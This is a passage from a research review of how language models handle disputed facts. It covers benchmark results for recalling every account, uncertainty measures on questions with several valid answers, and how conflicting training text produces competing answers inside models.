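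Faulty reference answers can't easily explain the main result. Even if all 206 questions on which no model gave every account were faulty and were excluded, Kimi K3, the best model, would give every account on only about 65% of the remaining 888. Some of those 888 questions also have doubtful reference answers, including the ones about Obama's birthplace. But a large share of the model's omissions would have to be justified for it to count as reliably complete.

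### Hints, guesses and the margin of error

Models probably mention more accounts under these test conditions than they would in ordinary use, partly because the prompt asks for every value on which sources disagree. The questions also often hint at a conflict, despite the instruction not to announce one. Many of those on the dataset's page ask for a figure "according to various accounts", and one refers to "reports that vary significantly on this statistic". The question about Mother Teresa mentions sources "that cite her baptism date as her true birthday", which nearly explains why there is a second date. A user who only asks when she was born is less likely to get both dates.

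The marking rules may also reward lucky guesses. Many pairs of reference answers differ by only a day or a year, such as 26 and 27 June for the writer Nora Ephron's death. The judge doesn't penalise extra values that a response presents as variants reported by sources, and it has no sources or search tool to check them. A response that gives 26 June and adds that some reports say the 25th or 27th could therefore get full credit even if the model had no memory of the 27th. Every question concerns a real disagreement, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would report one that doesn't exist. Asking undisputed questions with the same prompt would measure this.

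An omission, too, can have several causes. The model may never have learned the second account, may have failed to recall it, or may have recalled it and judged it wrong. It may also leave out a minor discrepancy to stay within the three-sentence limit. Follow-up questions about the missing value and about a false value that no source reports would help separate these causes.

The scores are less precise than they would be with 1,094 independent questions, because the questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts and some are close paraphrases. Kimi K3's score would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if all the questions were independent, and about 5 points if the model always got the same result on every question from one conflict. Comparing models on the same questions reduces some of this uncertainty, but Kimi K3's two-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is still too small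 to establish which is better.

GPT-5.6-Sol judged the responses and sorted the disagreements by type, and it was also one of the models tested. The check by human annotators allows a rough test for favouritism.

| Model | Complete recall, human annotators | Complete recall, GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | +1.5 |
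| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | +0.9 |

The judge scored its own responses most generously, but only by about half a point more than Gemini's. The four models ranked the same under the judge's and the annotators' scores, so this bias did not change their order. Kimi K3 and Gemini scored six to nine points lower here than in the main results, which suggests that the annotators marked only some of the questions or an earlier version of the set. The annotators also helped write the study, and they used the judge's criteria. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applied those criteria consistently, but doesn't test whether the reference answers belong in a good response.

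Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of ElephantBench, or results for models newer than the original 32. The best complete recall today is probably above 52.4%, since scores on other factual tests have risen quickly.

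## Telling several valid answers from not knowing

Suppose a model asked for Frederick Douglass's birth year answers 1817 half the time and 1818 the other half. Asked when a village football club began, it splits evenly between 1902 and 1905, but it is guessing because it has learned nothing about the club. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases, although only the first split matches a real disagreement between sources.

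### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the answer itself. More information reduces the first kind but not the second. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with weather forecasting. A forecaster who is sure the chance of rain is 50% faces aleatoric uncertainty, while one who estimates 20% from little data is epistemically uncertain about that estimate.

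Uncertainty about the football club is clearly epistemic, while uncertainty about which headache drug to name is clearly aleatoric because several drugs are right. Disputes between sources are harder to classify. Mother Teresa was born on one particular day, so doubt about the date seems epistemic. But a model learns from text, and the next web page about her could give either date no matter how many pages the model has already learned from, so the doubt also seems aleatoric. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, classify conflicting evidence as aleatoric.

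*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric cannot be reduced by any amount of the usual data, but can be removed by a single observation of another kind. The proof uses an abstract construction, but the result fits a disputed birth date well. One entry in a reliable birth register would help, but another thousand web pages copying either date would not.

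Whether uncertainty counts as reducible also depends on what a system can do next. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that the same doubt is irreducible for a chatbot that must answer now and reducible for one that can search or ask the user a question. They also show that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. For example, a learner may have narrowed the chance of an event to either 0 or 1 without being able to tell which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of them. A model that has narrowed a person's birth date to exactly two candidates is in much the same position.

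### When right answers look like doubt

Measures based on consistency treat disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* illustrates the problem with two questions. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen in 18 of 20 responses, and its estimated confidence is 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it again gives 18 correct responses out of 20, but six say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen. The estimated confidence for acetaminophen falls to 0.3, its share of the responses. Ibuprofen would get 0.6 by the same method, though neither answer is better than the other.

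The paper's benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions in six areas: awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Each area has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. Most come from Wikidata, and the wording hardly changes with the number of answers. For example, a question asking for one person who won a certain award between two years has more correct answers when the range of years is wider. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

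| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Confidence from asking whether the answer is true | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 |
| Confidence the model states with its answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

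When a question has more valid answers, accuracy rises and consistency falls. Some of the rise in accuracy is automatic, because a guess is more likely to be right when six answers count as correct. Consistency falls by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model but only 5.6 for the 8-billion one, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and so spreads its responses over them. Stated confidence barely changes, but this stability is no advantage, because confidence is above 90 for a model that is right about half the time.

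Consistency separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 on single-answer questions and 0.75 on the full mixture of questions with different numbers of answers. On the mixture, it still beat every method in which the model checks its own answer. The paper's conclusion that nearly all existing methods "collapse" on the mixture therefore seems too strong.

The proposed fix adds up the probabilities of a model's answers instead of looking at how they divide. It samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning, and gives each group $C_m$ the total probability of its responses, $P(C_m) = \sum_{s \in C_m} p(s)$. Confidence is then the sum over all groups above a threshold $\tau$:

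$$\text{Conf} = \sum_{m:\,P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

If a model gives ibuprofen a probability of 55% and acetaminophen 35%, the two add up to 90%, whereas ten scattered guesses at 2% each add up to only 20%. The probabilities have to come from the model itself because shares of the sample always add up to 100%. Without a threshold, those shares would give every question the same confidence, and in the experiment that version did no better than chance. The threshold made almost no difference to the main method, so that method can skip the grouping step too.

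The method's AUROC on the full mixture was 0.767, compared with 0.753 for plain consistency. The small gain is to be expected, because the sum measures whether a model concentrates on a few answers, not whether those answers are correct. A model that splits its answers between two made-up founding years for the football club gets a confidence near 1, and so does a model that has learned both of Douglass's birth years.

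MACE is also a poor guide to long-tail questions. It includes only subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and its automatic filters removed 92.4% of the subjects collected. It was tested on models up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have long since overtaken. On obscure subjects, where a model has often learned only one of the correct answers, consistency might fall less as the number of correct answers grows. Consistency did fall less on the regional questions, which were among the harder ones.

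### Asking for the whole list

The problem in the headache example partly disappears if the question asks for every answer. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that need more than one answer. Of these, 642 test factual knowledge, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and the rest test mathematics and common sense. Models gave all their answers to a question in one response. Yang and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and measured how closely they matched.

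Consistency predicted correctness slightly better on questions with several answers than on questions with one. On factual questions, the average AUROC for five models, including GPT-4, was 0.85 and 0.79 respectively. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap means little, but there was no sign of the loss that MACE found. This is probably because, when the correct response is a list, a model that has learned the whole list can repeat it, so variation between lists again points to missing knowledge.

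Measures based on single-token probabilities did become less reliable. The average AUROC of entropy at the first token of each answer fell from 0.75 to 0.69, since a model about to name one of three judges would be expected to divide its probability among them. For Llama 3 8B, on questions with more than ten answers, asking for the most likely and most common answers first raised the AUROC of entropy from 0.60 to 0.79, presumably because the instruction led the model to favor one answer at each step.

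For a disputed date, the equivalent test is to ask the model several times for every reported date and compare the lists. A model that has learned both reported dates for Mother Teresa's birth should keep returning the 26th and the 27th. If it has learned only the 26th but adds a second date anyway, that second date should change from list to list. MAQA doesn't test this, because its questions have several true answers rather than competing accounts.

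### Why the answer distribution cannot settle it

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the standard measures work with one right answer and break down with several. They compare the model's answer distribution $p$ with a true distribution $p^*$, which gives each valid answer its proper share. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

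$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

When a question has only one right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part becomes $-\ln p(y^*)$. High entropy then implies epistemic uncertainty. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.61, neither can have a probability above 70%. Epistemic uncertainty must therefore be at least $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36.

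Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If a model puts 95% on one answer, it is either nearly certain of the truth or nearly certain of something false. Tomov and colleagues rule out the bad case only on average. With $\bar{L}$ as the model's average value of $-\ln p(y^*)$ and $r$ as the share of questions on which it is this confident, the chance that a confident answer is right is at least

$$1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(0.05)\; r}.$$

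If the model is this confident on half the questions and $\bar{L}$ is 0.3, the guarantee is 80%. If $\bar{L}$ is 1.5, which means a typical probability of about 22% for the right answer, the guarantee drops to zero. Long-tail questions are likely to have a high $\bar{L}$, so even when there is only one right answer, the theory gives little assurance that a consistent answer about an obscure fact is correct.

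When a question has several valid answers, even the first guarantee fails. Suppose a model gives the 26th a probability of 70% and the 27th 30%. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is also 70–30, but $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20, if the 27th is the only right answer. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no measure that uses only the output, such as semantic entropy or a count of different answers, can distinguish them.

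Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If each of three models assigns all its probability to a different answer, the usual measure of disagreement is at its highest. But if all three answers are valid and equally common, the average of their predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues used English Wikipedia to estimate the true distribution of answers to each question. They rewrote questions from MAQA and AmbigQA to ask for one answer, searched for passages that mention both the subject and each valid answer, and had Google's Gemma 3 12B check that each passage states the fact. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so they estimated the distribution as 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They then measured how often each method correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty,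 where 0.5 is chance. They used TriviaQA as the single-answer comparison. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B, except for the last row, which combines it with a Llama and a Qwen model.

| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Small network that estimates epistemic uncertainty from the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
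| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The theory doesn't cover internal activity, so the third row is useful evidence that the problem isn't confined to sampling. On most questions, the versions of the models trained to follow instructions gave the same answer every time, even when several were valid, which leaves sampling methods no variation to measure.

These results look much worse than MACE's, mostly because the two papers define uncertainty differently. MACE tests whether an answer is right, while Tomov and colleagues test whether the model gives each right answer as often as Wikipedia does. A model that always says "Elsa" is never wrong, yet they score its epistemic uncertainty at about 0.9, because their procedure assigns 1% to valid answers that the model never gives. A model that is right half the time on a single-answer question scores only 0.69. MACE's test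 is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust one answer, and on that test consistency loses some accuracy but remains useful.

Wikipedia counts are a questionable standard for disputed facts. If most passages repeat a mistaken date, a model that repeats it as often as they do would count as having no epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues avoid this problem because their datasets list only valid answers. But they dropped every question on which a valid answer had no supporting passage, so the least documented answers are missing from the test. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, so the results don't depend on Wikipedia in particular.

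### Clarifying the question before measuring

If the answer distribution isn't enough, a method needs some further information. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, get it by changing the question. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "the 1967 film" and "the 2016 film" for the question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*.
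2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times.
3. A language model groups answers that mean the same.
4. The method compares the variation between clarifications with the variation within each one.

If $X$ is the question, $C$ a clarification and $Y$ the answer, the entropy $H$ of all the answers together splits as follows:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\, H(Y \mid X, C)}_{\text{within clarifications}}$$

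Suppose the model always says Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The total is 0.69 and all of it lies between the clarifications, so the question is ambiguous and the model has both answers. If the model instead gives each name half the time for both films, the total is still 0.69 but all of it lies within the clarifications, which suggests the model doesn't know the answers.

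Hou and colleagues tested whether the first term identifies ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5's answers to 200 questions from AmbigQA. The AUROC was 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.90 with the dataset's human-written ones, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The calculation therefore works fairly well, and most of the remaining errors come from poor clarifications.

Relying on a model to write clarifications is a serious weakness on rare facts, because the model can't clarify what it hasn't learned, and an ambiguous question then looks clear. Hou and colleagues quote Min and colleagues' remark that many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after a reader has looked at Wikipedia pages. With an obscure subject, the clarifying model might also invent a distinction, and the answering model might then invent an answer to fit it.

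The method also assumes that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from ambiguity in the question. This assumption fails when sources disagree. For example, clarifying what a question about Douglass's birth year means doesn't settle whether he was born in 1817 or 1818. A model that alternates between the two years will still do so after the clarification, and the method will count the variation as ignorance. Clarifications that each named a source would separate the two years, but the clarifying model could generate them only if it already had information about the dispute. Tomov and colleagues likewise note that clarification can't help when a clear question has several answers.

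### Feeding an earlier answer back

Iterative prompting changes the context and leaves the question alone. Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed it in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). The idea, as Tomov and colleagues describe it, is that a model with real knowledge is less likely to change its answer when a wrong one appears in front of the question. In their version, the method samples an answer, puts it into the prompt with the words "A possible answer to the question", and asks again. It then measures how much the second answer depends on the first:

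$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a)\, p(b \mid a)\, \ln \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p'(b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of the first answer, $p(b \mid a)$ is the probability of the second after the model has seen the first, and $p'(b)$ is the overall probability of the second. A score of zero means that seeing the first answer did not change the probability of the second.

The table applies the formula to three invented models. Each initially gives the 26th in 60% of responses and the 27th in 40%, so repeated sampling can't distinguish them.

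| Behaviour | After seeing the 26th | After seeing the 27th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestion | 26th in 60% | 26th in 60% | 0 |
| Repeats whatever it sees | 26th in 100% | 27th in 100% | 0.67 |
| Gives the other date | 27th in 100% | 26th in 100% | 0.67 |

The method would correctly accept the first model's variation as two valid answers and flag the second model as lacking the answer. It fails on the third model, which has learned both dates and supplies whichever one is missing, but gets the same score as the model that copies. Real models may behave a little like the third. Yan and Jia found that when a model writes a list, an answer already on the list lowers its own score and raises the scores of other correct answers.

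The method also assumes that being swayed is a sign of ignorance. Xu and colleagues' results are strong evidence against that, because misleading context swayed a model on questions it had always answered correctly. The problem is probably worst for rare facts, which a model may have learned too weakly to keep its answer when another is suggested. The method can also make the opposite error, since a model that has firmly learned a false date will give that date whatever alternatives it is shown, and score zero.

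Two groups have tried iterative prompting on questions with several valid answers, and both got poor results. Tomov and colleagues found it about as good as semantic entropy, and slightly better on MAQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much it helps to withhold the answers that a score marks as doubtful. A perfect score gets 1, and withholding answers at random gets 0. With Qwen3 14B, iterative prompting got 0.01 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy. It also did badly on TriviaQA, with 0.20 against 0.64, although Tomov and colleagues had found it nearly as good as semantic entropy there. The results may therefore depend heavily on details such as the prompt or the number of samples.

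### Estimating ambiguity first

Staliūnaitė and colleagues' own remedy is to estimate how ambiguous a question is and then interpret the uncertainty score accordingly. They train one small network to predict ambiguity from the scores. Two others learn to predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. If $\hat a$ is the estimated probability that a question is ambiguous, the final prediction is a weighted average of the two:

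$$\hat c = (1 - \hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

They also tried a simpler version that makes one error prediction and adjusts it by the estimated ambiguity. Their example is a question about the number of levels in *Pac-Man*, which has two accepted answers, 256 (the total) and 21 (the level after which the game stops getting harder). The predicted chance of an error was 74% from semantic entropy alone and close to zero after the adjustment. The model's answer was acceptable.

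With the weighted average, the rejection ratio for semantic entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. A combination of all six uncertainty scores gained only about 0.01 to 0.02. The estimates of ambiguity were rough, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. The network estimated the chance of ambiguity at 53% for *Pac-Man* and 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training rather than from recognising ambiguity. For these two datasets, the researchers also chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results, which tends to make the results look better.

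Their third dataset, the only one in these studies that deals with conflicting evidence, has a test set of 100 yes-or-no questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Telling the system which questions were disputed raised the rejection ratio for the combined scores from 0.50 to 0.97. But both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on a disputed question, so no model could get one wrong. Judging by the accuracy figures, Qwen3 14B made only eight errors, all on the 18 or so questions with one accepted answer. A system that knew which questions were disputed could mark every answer to them as safe and always be right, without any evidence that the model had learned either side of the dispute.

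## How conflicting training data becomes competing answers

A model may alternate between 26 and 27 August for Mother Teresa's birth because its training text contained both dates. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort such conflicts by where the incompatible accounts are:

- Intra-memory conflict: the model's weights contain both dates.
- Context-memory conflict: the weights contain the 26th, but a document in the prompt gives the 27th.
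- Inter-context conflict: the prompt contains two documents that give different dates.

The classification is still in use. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents whose saved memories contradict their stored instructions. This contradiction counts as inter-context conflict because the memories and instructions both reach the model through its prompt.

Researchers have studied intra-memory conflict the least. Of the 11 datasets in Xu and colleagues' survey, five test context-memory conflict, five test inter-context conflict, and only one, ParaRel, tests intra-memory conflict. ParaRel measures whether rewording a question changes a model's answer, not whether the model has learned conflicting accounts from different sources.

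The survey defines intra-memory conflict as a model giving different responses to questions that mean the same thing. It attributes this to faults in the training text, random sampling, and knowledge editing. Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by directly adjusting some of the weights, and it can leave the old answer in place for some wordings. The survey's definition is too broad for studying disputed facts because it includes random errors by a model that has learned only one account. The narrower meaning, which covers only incompatible accounts of one fact in the same weights, excludes those errors.

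### Why training reproduces the proportions

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss. The loss for each token in the training text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token.

Suppose that many documents contain the words "Mother Teresa was born on August", and that 70% continue with "26" and 30% with "27". If the model gives "26" a probability of $p$ and "27" the rest, its average loss is

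$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{0.7}{p} + \frac{0.3}{1-p} = 0, \quad \text{so } p = 0.7.$$

| Probability given to "26" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

A model that assigns 99% probability to the right date has more than twice the loss of one whose probabilities match the proportions in the training documents, because its loss is very high on the documents that give the 27th. The loss doesn't depend on which date is true. If 30 websites copied a wrong date from one book, and the developer kept all 30 pages in the training data, that date counts 30 times.

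The calculation assumes the preceding text is the same in every document. In practice it varies, and the loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions for each kind of text. Suppose three quarters of the documents are reference articles, 90% of which give the 26th, and the rest are quotation pages, 10% of which do. The overall share is still 70%, since $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. But the best prediction for the probability of the 26th is 90% after the opening of a reference article and 10% after that of a quotation page. A user's question resembles neither opening, so the overall share is only a rough guide to what a chatbot will answer.

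An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, appears to have learned two heights for Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland. Some websites give the height as 1,622 metres, although a 2016 survey measured it at 1,611. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, an article from around the start of 2025, reports the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations after "1,". The article calls the model GPT-3, though it is a successor to GPT-3. The model gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" 23.68%, while the next figure listed, "613", had only 0.13%. The large drop after the second height is good evidence that the model had learned both documented values and wasn't just guessing near the right one. We don't know whether the 75 to 24 split matches the proportions in the model's training text, because OpenAI has not released that text.

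GPT-4o gave the current height a probability of 99.3% and the old one 0.7%, and 494 of 500 sampled responses gave 1,611. When the article's author added an irrelevant sentence about having 1,622 dollars in the bank before the question, the probability of the old height rose to 67.9%. This increased the odds of the old height over the current one by a factor of about 300.

The author argues that this worked only because the model had already learned the old height, and that a balance of 100,000 dollars would not have produced a mountain of 100,000 metres. That is probably right, but the model could reject 100,000 metres simply because no mountain is that high. A balance of 1,633 dollars would be a better control, because 1,633 metres is a believable height that no source reports. The bank balance did not affect the answer from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which explained that 1,622 metres was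 an older figure, but Gemini gave 1,622 metres when asked for a table of the highest point in each Australian state.

### What changes the proportions

Small models can fail to learn the proportions at all. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems with only correct solutions, then compared the probability each model assigned to a correct solution with the probability it assigned to a set of wrong ones. A model with 86 million parameters assigned 99.7% of the combined probability to the correct solution. A model with 3.5 million assigned it only 64.1%, although its training data contained none of the wrong solutions. A small model asked about Mother Teresa could similarly assign substantial probability to dates that no training document contains.

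The number of repetitions matters as well as the ratio. Seven documents against three is the same ratio as 7,000 against 3,000, but three mentions may be too few for a model to learn anything from them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, and that this relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger. The less common account of a rare fact is therefore harder to learn, both because it is outnumbered and because it has few mentions in total. This fits the ElephantBench results, in which models more often gave every account when more web pages supported the less common one.

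How often a name appears in the training data also affects how well a model can use a fact starting from that name. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that the open model OLMo2-13B recognised facts linking a common name and a rare one more readily when the common name was the subject. A model might therefore have learned an account but fail to give it when the question starts from the less common name.

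A model can prefer one of two conflicting accounts because of the style it is written in, even when both appear equally often in the training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. One set appeared in five biographies in one style (such as a newspaper's), and the other in five biographies in a different style (such as a novel's). They trained Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each version. The table shows how often the version from the first style had the higher probability, where 50% means no preference.

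| Styles compared | All facts | Birth dates |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching their style. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger Pythia models.

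Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, neutral biographies backed the first group's version over the second's by up to nine to one. The model then favoured the first group even on other people, for whom each group had exactly one biography. It also learned to favour newspaper issues numbered below 1,000 over later ones. A model can therefore favour an account because its source agreed with other documents about unrelated facts.

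Further training can undo these preferences. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when neutral biographies supported both equally, and it reversed when the biographies supported the novels nine to one. But all these experiments used invented people and gave extra training to finished models, since training new ones from scratch would have cost too much. The experiments show that models can use such cues, but they don't measure how much the cues matter in ordinary training.

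Training a model to be a chatbot can also hide a competing answer. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, models trained to follow instructions usually gave the same answer every time, even to questions with several valid answers. So if a chatbot gives one answer 99 times out of 100, that is weak evidence that its training text favored that answer as heavily.

### Facts with a history of edits

Real disagreements are messier than those in experiments with invented people. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used edit histories to find real facts on which training text probably conflicts. It started from PopQA, the set of Wikidata questions by Mallen and colleagues, and counted how often editors had changed each value in Wikidata. It classified facts with no edits as static and those with more than one edit as changing.

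The disputed facts came from reversions in the histories of Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor changes a word and the next changes it back. The two words became rival answers. Edits by anonymous users and pairs of words with nearly the same meaning were dropped to filter out vandalism and rephrasing. A language model wrote a question for each remaining pair, and people checked the results, though their agreement was only moderate (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

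The dataset contains 2,500 static, 2,495 changing and 694 disputed questions, each with two short passages that support different answers. For disputed questions, the passages are the two versions from the edit history. For the others, one passage comes from Wikipedia and the other is a copy with the answer replaced by a similar name.

Marjanović and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. They measured conflict within each model by the semantic entropy of ten closed-book responses. They then added a passage and counted how often the model changed its answer to match the passage.

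| Model | Entropy: static | Entropy: changing | Entropy: disputed | Switched: static | Switched: changing | Switched: disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 61% | 45% | 60% |

All three models switched most often on static facts and least often on changing ones, though a model might be expected to hold on to a fact that has never changed and give way more easily on one for which it has learned several values. Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers, calls this counter-intuitive in the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* and warns that supplying documents may work worst on the facts that most need updating.

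The evidence that conflict in the weights causes this resistance is weak, though. Entropy was not consistently higher for changing or disputed facts, and for Llama 2 it was slightly lower for changing facts than for static ones. The measure is also doubtful. Marjanović and colleagues averaged the negative log-probabilities of groups of responses with the same meaning, so a long answer can raise the score simply because any exact wording of it is unlikely. Their averages run from 10 to 19, whereas semantic entropy calculated from group sizes cannot exceed 2.30 for ten responses.

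The number of edits predicted resistance better than entropy did. For Llama 2 on changing facts, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with how far a passage shifted the answers, compared with 0.003 for entropy. But that accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Without a passage, the models answered just 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly, so many of the switches must have replaced wrong guesses rather than facts the models had learned.

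The Mount Bartle Frere example seems to contradict these results, because a passing mention of a competing answer the model had learned easily changed its response. The results may differ because the altered passages in DYNAMICQA usually named a similar person or thing, which the model may not have learned as an answer for that fact. That can't be the whole explanation, because both answers to a disputed question came from real edits, and the models still switched slightly less often on those questions than on static facts.

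### Where the answers compete inside a model

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for intra-memory conflict in the internal activity of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography that differed only in the university or employer. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and a clean copy on one biography per person. A prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then made the model choose between the two versions.

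To see how the choice developed, they converted the internal numbers at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. The clean copy then became almost completely certain, with an entropy close to 0. In the conflicted copy, entropy rose again towards 1, the value for an even split between two names if entropy is measured in bits. The other three models had the same pattern, with the conflict appearing in the last few layers.

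Pham and colleagues then tried to change the conflicted copy's answer. They used only people for whom it gave the second version, and counted how often an intervention made it give the first. In one method, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that of the clean copy. In another, they ran the model once to record the activity of the attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that most favoured the first version, leaving out any that also favoured the second. They then ran the model again with the recorded activity multiplied by five.

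They repeated the tests with real subjects from DYNAMICQA. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Model | Replace one layer: invented people | Replace one layer: real facts | Amplify heads: invented people | Amplify heads: real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 98.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.8% | 87.1% |
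| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 97.0% | 55.5% |

A model that gives one account can therefore often produce the other after a change to a few heads, between 5 and 14 on average. This is evidence that the other account was still stored, and that a wrong or incomplete answer need not mean that training erased the alternative. The high rates are weaker evidence about where the accounts are stored, because the researchers chose heads that raised the score of the wanted answer, and amplifying those heads would be expected to produce it. Random heads did worse in a related test, which shows that the choice of heads mattered.

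Real facts were harder to change, probably because they had already appeared in many other training documents. Even these conflicts were partly artificial, since Pham and colleagues created them by training the models on altered passages. They also studied only attention, although the feed-forward networks may store much of a model's factual knowledge.

They found no sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts. When they replaced only the heads that mattered for at least half of the invented people, the answer changed in 5% to 52% of cases for invented people and 3% to 29% for real facts. They suggest that separate pathways retrieve each account and that the stronger signal determines the answer. If so, a new wording could change the answer by strengthening one pathway, without the model comparing the two accounts. The upper ends of those ranges are high enough that some shared machinery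 remains possible.

### Whether training favours the truth

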